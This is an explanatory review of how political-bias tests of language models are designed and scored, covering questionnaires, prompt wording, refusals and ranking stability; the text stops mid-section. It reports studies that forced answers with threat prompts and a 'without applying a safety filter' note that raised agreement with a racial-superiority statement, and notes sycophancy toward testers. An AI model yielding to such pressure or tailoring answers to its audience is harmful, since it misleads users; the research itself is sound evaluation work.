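# Testing language models for political bias: how the design of the test changes the result

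## What a test of political bias measures

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about taxes, immigration and elections. Since late 2022, researchers have tried to measure whether the models' answers favour one political side. Most have borrowed their method from opinion surveys, giving the model a list of political questions and turning its answers into a score. The scores have mostly fallen between the centre and the moderate left. How far left they fall depends a good deal on how the tester words the questions, what form the answers may take and who reads them. Testers also use "bias" to mean several different things. A test's instrument is its questions or tasks together with the rule for scoring them.

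### One statement on its way to a score

The Political Compass Test is a public questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", that has been online since 2001. Visitors answer each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site then computes a weighted sum and places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from -10 to +10 (My Democracy School, *The Political Compass*, 2022). The Political Compass justifies the social axis with cases such as France's National Front, which is labelled "far right" although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'.

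A language model cannot tick a box on a website, so the tester has to write a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) began with "What is your opinion on the following proposition:", followed by the statement and the four numbered options. It could also have asked for the model's "view" or listed the options in another order. Some testers also assign the model a role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) told models to pretend to be a US voter, a member of Congress or a Supreme Court justice. A model's prompt sensitivity is the variation in its answers when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but the meaning does not.

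Many chatbots respond to a Political Compass Test statement by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, which the test cannot score. Most testers therefore add a line such as "You have to pick one of the four options", which makes the item a forced choice. The alternative is an open-ended item, which the model answers in free text. For example, Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post about the statement. The same model often gives different answers in the two formats.

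A model's answer can also depend on chance. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Suppose it gives "Disagree" 60% and "Agree" 40%. The temperature setting controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over the candidates. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so practically all of a hundred runs will give "Disagree". At temperature one, about forty of the hundred will give "Agree". This variation across repeated samples of the same prompt is called response entropy. If a model has almost no response entropy on a question, and so gives the same answer in practically every sample, the question is called a locked item.

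A simple program can then score a forced-choice answer by looking for the label. Free text needs a judge, either a person or another language model, to read the answer and score it for political slant or, as here, for agreement with the statement. Röttger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. An answer might contain three paragraphs on the trade-offs of taxing high incomes and end with the remark that many economists would raise the top rate. One judge might score that as disagreement with the statement and another as neutral, and neither would be obviously wrong.

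The last step turns many answers into one number. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, publish a formula that is simple enough to follow by hand. They label each statement by the side that would agree with it, so "The rich are too highly taxed" counts as right-wing, and they pair it with a version that expresses the opposite. For the statements of each side they compute

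bias = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

and the total is the right-wing bias minus the left-wing bias, divided by two. It runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model answers the tax statement ten times, with two agreements, five disagreements and three neutral answers. That gives -0.3. On the opposite statement, that the rich pay too little, it agrees six times, disagrees once and stays neutral three times, which gives +0.5. The total is (-0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = -0.4. A tester who throws the neutral answers away gets -0.57 from the same twenty texts.

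Testing a statement together with its opposite keeps a model that agrees with whatever it reads from appearing biased. Such a model would agree with both the right-wing statement and the left-wing one, so its scores would cancel out to zero. If the test included only the right-wing statement, the model would appear to firmly oppose taxing the rich.

### Questionnaires that match voters to parties

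The Political Compass Test has weaknesses as a survey. Faulborn and colleagues point out that its makers have documented little about how they developed its 62 statements or on whom they pretested them, and that one statement concerns astrology. Many researchers have turned instead to voter-advice questionnaires, which match respondents to political parties by comparing each respondent's answers to a list of policy statements with the parties' own answers.

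Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the federal agency for civic education (bpb), is the best-known voting advice tool. People used it 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). It has 38 statements, and bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?* lists four possible responses: agree, disagree, neutral or skip. Young voters draft 80 to 100 statements in workshops, and the final 38 are chosen partly because the parties disagree on them, according to *In use millions of times*, a page by the tool's design agency, 3pc. The list is therefore good at telling parties apart, but it leaves out whatever they agree on.

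The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule, set out in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), gives two points when respondent and party take the same position, one point when exactly one of them is neutral, and none when they oppose each other. Statements that the respondent marks as important count double. Skipped statements are left out of the total, but neutral answers are included. A model that answers "neutral" to all 38 statements therefore gets at least half the points with every party, and its best match is the party with the most neutral positions. If the tester records those answers as skips instead, the model gets no score. This matters in practice because Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found that smaller models often stayed neutral on the Wahl-O-Mat, particularly in English. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*,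 later used the Wahl-O-Mat score and reported a lean toward left-wing parties, strongest in the larger models.

The European questionnaire EU&I reverses the tax statement: "Taxation on the wealthiest part of the population should be increased". It codes answers from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement, with neutral at 50, and excludes "no opinion". Switzerland's Smartvote has no middle value on its standard questions. The *Methodology for the Voting Advice / Matching* of smartvote Tibet, written for the 2021 Tibetan exile elections, codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0.

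Even when the answers stay the same, the formula can change which candidate matches a voter best. Until 2025, Smartvote measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between voter and candidate, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their answers. It now uses the "city block" distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences, and its *Voting recommendation* acknowledges that the match percentage depends on the formula. Suppose candidate A completely contradicts a voter on one question, a difference of 100 points, and matches on three, while candidate B matches on one and is 50 points off on the other three. B is the better match by straight-line distance, at about 87 to A's 100, but A is the better match by city-block distance, at 100 to B's 150.

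### Four things that go by the name of bias

Aldahoul and colleagues would rather avoid the word "bias", so they measure ideology, as a pattern of expressed positions. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, so political bias presupposes a true neutral point, which nobody has defined well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the field has no agreed definition of political bias, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides its own definition into five axes. The word is too common to avoid, but it helps to know which of four measurements it refers to.

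Most questionnaires measure the stance a model states, which can vary with how the test asks for it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models describe themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual statements place them in the libertarian left.

A tester can also examine the slant of a model's writing instead of its opinions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines four methods, one of which compares a model's language with that of Republican and Democratic legislators in the US.

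Measuring unequal treatment requires comparing two answers. Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests on one topic from opposing political sides and checks for even-handedness, meaning whether the model treats both equally well. A model that gave one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points would score low. Anthropic separately scores whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the same idea to international conflicts and includes fictional countries among its controls, to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency between two answers for favouritism. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a GPT-5 judge sometimes mistakenly rated a pair as even-handed when one answer, though polite and neutral, had not engaged with the request.

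A test can also measure the slant that readers perceive, which depends on who the readers are. Stanford GSB describes a study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer in which more than 10,000 people in the US rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning.

The four can give different results for the same chatbot, as an invented case shows. A newspaper tests a chatbot for its website. Whenever the staff ask whether the rich are taxed too much, it declines to take a side, so it states no stance. When they request one essay for a higher top tax rate and one for a lower rate, the two are equally good. Then a reader asks how taxes on high incomes work, and the chatbot writes four paragraphs on loopholes and inequality and half a sentence on investment. This text has a clear slant, which the staff could not have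 found with either of the earlier tests. A panel of the paper's subscribers might still call it neutral if they are used to reading about taxes in those terms. Another chatbot might explain the tax system without slant but refuse to write the essay for a lower rate, so it would pass on slant and fail on even-handedness.

### Does the result repeat, and does it bear on the use?

Reliability is the degree to which a result repeats, and any report of it has to state what the tester held fixed. Aldahoul and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero and repeated the identical prompts. Median agreement between runs was above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they reworded the instruction, agreement fell to about 0.7, a drop that the repeated runs could not have predicted. They conclude that the positions are essentially invariant to the wording, which seems generous,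 since 0.7 leaves room for a fair number of changed answers.

A test is valid if its score bears on what the tester makes claims about. A test can give the same result every time and still not be valid. In 2023, AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticized a widely reported paper that had found ChatGPT to be liberal. By its account, the researchers had tested an older model that was not in ChatGPT, using a prompt that no ordinary user would type. The newsletter also argued that what matters most is how chatbots behave in regular use, which depends on what users ask as well as on the model.

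Some evidence suggests that a model's stated positions are separate from its influence on users. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, US voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue one side, voters' attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no persuasive effect in the ordinary conversations, although the same models had measurable positions.

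A test is deployment-relevant if its prompts, settings and scoring resemble the use that the tester makes a claim about. Röttger and colleagues recommend such tests, and also recommend that researchers limit their claims to the setting they tested. The setting includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt of its own chat service and notes that such prompts can change even-handedness noticeably. Its results therefore apply more directly to that service than to another company's product built on Claude with different instructions. Forced-choice tests can also be deployment-relevant. If a company uses a model to sort posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", a test that asks for single labels resembles that use more closely than one that asks for essays.

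### What a score of zero can mean

A model can score zero, which looks like the good result, for several reasons. Aldahoul and colleagues recall an old finding that a voter who comes out as a moderate may hold moderate opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other. A model may also come out as moderate because it refuses to answer. The table shows four invented models answering statements on tax, health care, policing and immigration, in that order, with -1 for a left-wing answer, +1 for a right-wing one and 0 for a neutral one.

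| Invented model | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Random | +1, -1, -1, +1 | -1, -1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| Refusing | no answers | no answers | 0 if refusals count as neutral, otherwise none |
| Cancelling | -1, -1, +1, +1 | -1, -1, +1, +1 | 0 |

A user who asks about policing would get very different replies from the moderate model and the cancelling one. To tell the four models apart, a tester needs the answers to individual items, at least two runs and a count of refusals. Aldahoul and colleagues measure inconsistency by the variance across items, but when every answer is +1 or -1, the variance equals one minus the square of the average. At an average of zero it is always 1, so it can't distinguish the random model from the cancelling one.

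Their breakdown by issue is more informative. Mistral Large, a French model, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. In their voter-survey data, though, liberal and conservative answers rarely seem to cancel out fully. Counting each model's position on each issue separately, about half were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

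Real models can also score zero for reasons unrelated to political balance. Aldahoul and colleagues tested a base model from the Mistral Nemo family, which lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when the order was reversed, so its average over both orders would look perfectly balanced. Faulborn and colleagues also found that base models scored near zero, with large statistical uncertainty, and that the phrase introducing the statement could determine whether such a model scored left or right. In the AI Snake Oil trial, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the 62 Political Compass statements.

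This ambiguity becomes a practical problem when developers steer a model, which means deliberately shifting its behaviour. The simplest method is a persona prompt, such as "answer as a conservative voter". Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples and changes the model itself. A developer can also add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that strengthens or weakens a trait. The vector is multiplied by a number called the steering strength, and a negative strength pushes the trait the opposite way. Suppose a developer steers the model whose left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out to the right. Its answer on tax moves from left-wing to neutral, but an unintended side effect is that it now refuses the immigration question, which it used to answer from the right. If refusals count as neutral, the average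 is still zero, although two of the four answers have changed.

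## Experiments that vary the format and wording of the question

A researcher can find out how much of a score comes from the test by keeping the model and the statements the same and changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Röttger and colleagues did this with the Political Compass Test in January 2024, and most later work starts from their results.

They first reviewed earlier research and found 12 articles that had given the test to a language model. Ten made the model choose one of the test's answers, and one of those teams described its prompt as offering the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The other two articles let the model write freely and used a classifier to sort its answers into agreement and disagreement. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, and seven tested no other model. Only three checked whether their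 results held up under anything other than repeating the same prompts.

### Forcing a model to choose

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models all 62 statements with the four options, but did not tell them to pick one. They counted an answer as valid if it chose a single option. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave valid answers to 6.5% of the statements, and the version with 13 billion to 45.2%. The highest rates were 75.8% and 71.0%, from two versions of Mistral 7B.

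Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides of the statement in 63 and for one side in 22, and it declined to answer in only 6. Most of the invalid answers were closer to short essays than to refusals, and a user might find them more useful than a ticked box. Testers who discard invalid answers will miss cases where a model says it cannot express an opinion and then argues for one side.

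The researchers next added instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". A stronger one said that the model had to pick an option or the user would lose their job, and the strongest added that the user's grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers whatever the threat, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6% valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped doing so once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. One of the Mistral models gave 100% valid answers under every instruction. Comparing models under a single forcing prompt therefore covers different shares of the test for different models.

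Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model has to be forced to take sides, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model. One counterargument is that pollsters also press undecided voters to say which way they lean, and the answers are often informative. But pollsters can eventually compare those answers with an election result. There is no similar check for a chatbot that normally declines to choose, unless someone deploys it in a task where it has to.

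### Ten wordings of one question

To test wording, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question and tried them on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had given the most valid answers. They kept everything else the same and used a temperature of zero.

GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but -3.2 and -4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral scored -3.6 and -5.2 when asked for its "perspective", and -6.0 and -3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statements. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout, but each moved by about three points. The researchers note that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's own chart for the 2020 election. That comparison is weakened by the chart itself, because its placement of the two candidates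 so close together is open to doubt.

"Perceives" produced Mistral's most left-wing economic score and GPT-3.5's least left-wing one. The same word moves different models in different directions, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every model's score.

Reporting only the coordinates also leaves out which answers changed. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14.

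In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also found that the phrasing of the prompt significantly changes the score. Fine-tuning changed it too, but fine-tuning on politically rich text did not shift scores differently from fine-tuning on neutral text. They found the same pattern with 8 Values, a similar questionnaire, so the problem is not limited to the Political Compass.

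### Boxes against free text

Röttger and colleagues then removed the options and asked the same two models to respond to each statement in free text and take a clear stance. In a sample of 200 texts, the GPT-4 judge's labels matched the researchers' in 99% of cases for Mistral and in all cases for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. The reverse never happened. Free-text answers were somewhat more stable under rewording, contradicting each other on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, but the researchers suspect this is partly because the models tended to disagree with everything in that format.

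They also report that the free-text answers were more right-wing and more libertarian, but this is based on a small number of changed items. Their percentages are consistent with four of six changed economic items moving right for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. On the social axis, 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral went in the libertarian direction. That looks more like a political shift, but the way the test weights its social items could explain it without one.

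### Three hundred versions of the same test

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, published in September 2026, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues varied many things at once, whereas Röttger and colleagues varied one at a time. They tested eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (4 to 32 billion). They tested each model at three levels of quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

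The researchers varied the test's language (14 languages), the introductory context (six versions, including none), the wording of the instruction (five versions), whether the question or the answer options came first, and how the options were labelled (such as with capital letters or numbers) and arranged. When they gave the model a political persona, they also varied how they described it. With a persona, there are 134,400 possible combinations, far too many to run, so the team drew 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over every factor. Each language came up about 21 times and each instruction about 60 times. With 62 statements, the 300 versions give 18,600 measurements for each combination of model, precision level and persona condition.

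In the main experiment, the researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to the four option labels as its next token, instead of having it write an answer. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and computed the expected score. This removes the randomness of sampling. It also removes refusals and in effect forces a choice, because the calculation ignores every token except the four labels. A model that would almost certainly have begun with "As an AI" still receives a political position, based on whatever small probability it gave to the labels.

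Language had the largest effect, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction came next, along with the wording of the persona where there was one. The order in which the question and options appeared mattered less, as did the arrangement of the options, although the arrangement had a noticeable effect on some social-axis results. Quantization mattered least. Nearly all the effects were statistically significant, but that means little with 5,400 versions per model, so the researchers rightly focus on the size of the effects.

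The half-point figure and the three-point shifts that Röttger and colleagues found measure different things. The effect sizes in *Navigating the digital spectrum* are standard deviations, a measure of typical spread, while the earlier figure is the distance between the two most extreme of ten results. Ten draws from a bell curve usually span about three standard deviations, so GPT-3.5's range of 2.5 points on the social axis corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, which is at the top of the range for language.

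Some wordings shift the results in a consistent direction. One of the introductory notes was an instruction to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the version of the experiment where models wrote out their answers, this note moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On a scale from 0 for strong disagreement to 3 for strong agreement, it raised average agreement by 1.32 for a statement of racial superiority and by 1.20 for the statement on astrology. The increase for astrology suggests that the models became more willing to agree with statements in general, and the test scores much of that agreement as authoritarianism.

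### Why always picking the first option looks political

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. Debevc and colleagues calculated the score of a model that ignored the statements and always picked the first option. With the options in their usual order, it would score about (0, +4.36), which is at the centre on economics and clearly authoritarian on social questions.

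The scoring weights explain this. The Political Compass does not publish them, so the researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and worked out the weights from the scores it returned. On 50 sets held out as a check, their reconstruction was off by about 0.003 points. In the reconstruction, 18 statements count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. One statement, on restricting monopolies in a free market, counts toward neither.

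On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing on nine statements and right-wing on the other nine, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores zero. The social statements split 31 to 12, so the same answer to all of them leaves 19 that push the score in one direction. Moving from one extreme answer to the other on a social statement changes the score by 0.47 points on average, so an extreme answer moves it about 0.235 points from the middle. Nineteen of these add up to about 4.5 points, close to the 4.36 that the researchers report. The artefact depends on the uneven split. The researchers attribute it to the larger number of social statements, but with an even split, constant answers would cancel out however many statements there were.

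The direction of the artefact is less certain than its size. The paper identifies the first option as "strongly disagree", which would make disagreement the authoritarian answer on most social statements. But two results suggest that agreement is usually the authoritarian answer. The note about safety filters made models agree more and moved them toward the authoritarian end, and the models Röttger and colleagues tested mostly became more libertarian when they switched from agreeing to disagreeing. If agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the 43 social statements, then +4.4 is roughly the score of a model that always strongly agrees, and one that always strongly disagrees would score about -4.4.

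More frequent disagreement, regardless of content, would also account for the libertarian shift in free text. It would move 31 of every 43 changed answers on social statements, or 72%, in the libertarian direction. The observed share was 69% for Mistral and 85% for GPT-3.5. Each model changed only 13 answers, so neither figure is clear evidence of a change in political position.

Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options to cancel out preferences for a position or a label. The table shows which option a model would pick in each arrangement under two strategies that ignore the options' content.

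| Arrangement | Options from top to bottom | Always the top option | Always the label "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A strongly disagree … D strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | A strongly agree … D strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | D strongly disagree … A strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D strongly agree … A strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree |

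Either strategy picks each extreme twice, so its average is zero. The smallest Gemma model behaved much like this. Across all versions of the test, its most likely answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, as expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70% on both axes. Layout alone therefore doesn't explain its lean, although nearly a third of its answers still pointed the other way.

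The four arrangements do not protect against a model that always agrees, because it will choose "agree" wherever that option appears. Testers need reversed statements to control for this.

### Writing an answer before choosing

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write a free-text answer in English, then added a short prompt such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four labels as before. Compared with direct choice, this ordinary chat format moved the scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, but the uncertainty intervals that allow for differences between models include zero for both shifts. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the shifts grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points.

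These figures are rough because only 12 versions of the prompt per model matched exactly between the two experiments. A comparison within the Qwen family, whose models can run with or without extended reasoning, is better supported. Those models scored 0.33 points further left on economics with reasoning (interval 0.18 to 0.56), and showed no consistent change on the social axis. The two modes also differed in temperature and maximum answer length, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

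The leftward economic shift is the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues reported for free text. Both results are uncertain, so the safest reading is that writing first can change the score, but nobody can yet predict in which direction for a new model.

### A questionnaire with a better pedigree

Some of the instability might come from the Political Compass itself, because its statements are loaded and its scoring is unpublished. Faulborn and colleagues therefore added items on political leaning from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. This made 89 statements in total. The researchers presented each statement in three versions (original, reworded and reversed), with ten different introductions. Eleven models each answered every combination three times, giving 88,110 answers.

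A fine-tuned classifier labelled the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded every answer on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, about a third of the data. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it probably removes many of the hedged answers that a chatbot user would see.

No model came out clearly on the right with either questionnaire, but the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, especially GPT-3.5. One reason may be how the statements are framed. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The researchers present this as a difference between the questionnaires, but it could equally be explained by a tendency of the model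 to agree with statements.

The two questionnaires ranked the 11 models similarly but not identically. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.6 on the cultural one. These values mean that, of the 55 pairs of models, about 8 switched order on the economic dimension and about 11 on the cultural one.

Changing the prompt's introduction also affected the results, most of all when it asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a written answer. These changes affected assistant models less than base models, except for GPT-3.5. The base version of Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement". A scientifically sound survey is a better source of statements, but the results would still be sensitive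 to the prompt.

### Refusals as an answer of their own

Whether a test drops refusals or counts them as neutral can determine its result. Suppose that in 100 responses, a model avoids taking a position 92 times, gives six left-wing answers and gives two right-wing ones. On a scale from -1 (left) to +1 (right), it scores -0.5, a strong lean, if refusals are dropped, and -0.04, practically no lean, if they are counted as neutral.

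Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid this choice by measuring separately how often a model avoids a position and which way it leans when it takes one. They put 105 statements on US politics to six models, 105 times each, and let them answer in free text. Another model sorted the answers into four grades of agreement and a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". The researchers then used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the properties of the questions and of the respondents together. The chance that a model avoids a statement follows the curve

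P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's general tendency to avoid such statements, β is how high that tendency must be before avoidance becomes likelier than not, and α is how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from the rest. The second stage uses only the answers that took a position and estimates how far left or right they lean.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) avoided 92.55% of the questions, and a small Llama model avoided 55.02%. Versions that the researchers fine-tuned and instructed to be liberal or conservative avoided between 0.42% and 12.56%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models are far less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

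The separation is useful, but the data don't fully support that conclusion. The estimate of ChatGPT's lean rests on the roughly 7% of answers in which it took a position, and those may not be representative of the rest. In the second stage, both standard models fell between their liberal and conservative versions, but that is an easy standard to meet because those versions were deliberately partisan. An answer can also avoid taking a position and still be one-sided, as some "invalid" answers in the study by Röttger and colleagues were. The category of answers that avoid a position would need to be split into those that cover both sides and those that disclaim an opinion before arguing for one side.

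Refusals can also lead researchers to exclude a model entirely. Aldahoul and colleagues left four models out of their breakdown by issue because of excessive refusals, unstable answers or a tendency to choose answers in certain positions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were among them. Excluding these models is a defensible way to protect the comparison, but it leaves the breakdown without results for two models from one of the largest AI companies.

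### Adding example answers

Another approach aims to make the model's answers more stable by giving it examples first. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) placed 60 questions from the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, with one real politician's answers, before the question they wanted to test. The model then had to predict how that politician would answer the test question. They repeated this with the answers of up to 192 members of the Swiss parliament. They defined bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who answered "yes".

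To measure stability, they wrote 50 paraphrases of each of seven target questions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the standard deviation of the bias across paraphrases was 30.1 percentage points without examples and 11.5 with them. The drop was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter version, from 23.3 to 16.2, and smaller still for GPT-3.5, from 25.2 to 21.7.

Random answers to the 60 questions worked nearly as well for the smaller models, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like rather than from the politicians' views. But random answers also changed the bias score, sometimes from positive to negative, and the last example before the target question had a particularly strong influence. The method therefore makes the results less sensitive to the wording of the question but somewhat sensitive to the examples.

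The base version of the OLMo model, which answered "no" to every question for every politician, gave the steadiest result in the experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

A model that predicted every politician perfectly would have a bias of zero by this method, whatever it writes when a user asks it about the retirement age. Haller and colleagues accept this and define bias as a failure to adjust to the context. That definition is more useful for simulating survey respondents than for finding out what a chatbot tells its users.

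### Do rankings survive a change of wording?

A tester can argue that comparisons between models are sound even though absolute positions are unreliable. If every model is a bit further left under one prompt than under another, the order stays the same. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for this view in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave 26 models three questionnaires, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, with several versions of the prompt. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the scores, and over 96% of the models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

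*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. The researchers asked models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions and paraphrased the prompt. Smaller models sometimes switched their vote, while larger ones rarely did, and the models' overall agreement with the political parties stayed stable across all the paraphrases.

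Even when differences between models account for 90% of the variance, the models can change order more than one might expect, because the standard deviation between models is only about three times the standard deviation within a model. Models at opposite ends of the group will keep their order, but near neighbours may well swap, and there are many near neighbours because almost all the models are in one quadrant.

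Differences in prompt wording can reverse the ranking of two models, as data from Röttger and colleagues show. When the prompt asked both models how they "perceive" the statements, Mistral was more libertarian, scoring -3.5 to GPT-3.5's -1.9. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead, it scored -4.4. So if one study used the "perceive" prompt for Mistral and another used the "state" prompt for GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 would appear more libertarian. Comparisons within one study that uses the same prompts for every model are much safer than comparisons between published scores.

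Larger changes to the prompt shift models' answers more. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models' direct answers on 24 political issues with their answers under four other ways of prompting, some of which presented arguments to the model. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, which the paper treats as substantial consistency, but it changed at least once in the other 45%. Mistral's stance changed on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini was the most persistent. Two models that give similar answers to a direct question can therefore differ considerably in how easily a user could change their stances.

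Changing the answer format can reverse how models rank. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three models as multiple choice, rating scales and open questions, and found that some rankings flipped. The study measured gender bias in only three small models, so the result may not carry over to politics. Still, the evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from varying the wording within one format, so it gives weaker support to a claim that one chatbot will be more left-wing than another when both are writing essays.

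### What these experiments leave out about ordinary use

A questionnaire prompt is worded differently from an ordinary request, and it may also give the model clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six frontier models with the Political Compass and two instruments from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They conclude that standard tests partly measure sycophancy, models' tendency to adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to, in this case the presumed tester. If so, averaging over hundreds of rewordings won't remove the effect, because every version still reads like a political test.

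Another limitation of the average position over 300 versions of the test is that it does not estimate what a typical user reads. Debevc and colleagues gave equal weight to each of their 14 languages, each instruction and each arrangement of the options, which is a good design for finding out which factors matter. But users of a real product are not split evenly between Slovenian, Persian and English, and hardly any of them number their options. Sensitivity to wording is also more than an error to average away. If a model responds differently when asked for its "thoughts" than when asked for its "view", users will get different answers depending on which word they use.

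The free-text experiments are closer to ordinary use, but Röttger and colleagues still told the models to take a clear stance, which many users never do. Someone who wants help with a school essay on rent control may not ask for an opinion, and a label of "agree" or "disagree" doesn't show whether the model's choice of arguments is slanted. Lim and Röttger (2026) come closer to this kind of use with 36,000 realistic prompts that ask models to write about 60 political issues.

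## Studies that put the same models through different instruments

Several researchers have gone beyond rewording questions and tested the same models with instruments that differ in their questions, answer formats and scoring rules. If a model has a stable political position, its result on one instrument should help predict its result on another.

### A questionnaire and a ballot paper

The most direct test uses Swiss politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire from the 2023 parliamentary election and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. Nine flagship models from nine companies then voted on 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026. In the main version, each model read the short German summary from the government's official booklet and had to answer yes or no. Google's Gemini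 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these ballots, which left eight models.

On Smartvote, Barmettler scored a model's agreement with a party as

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

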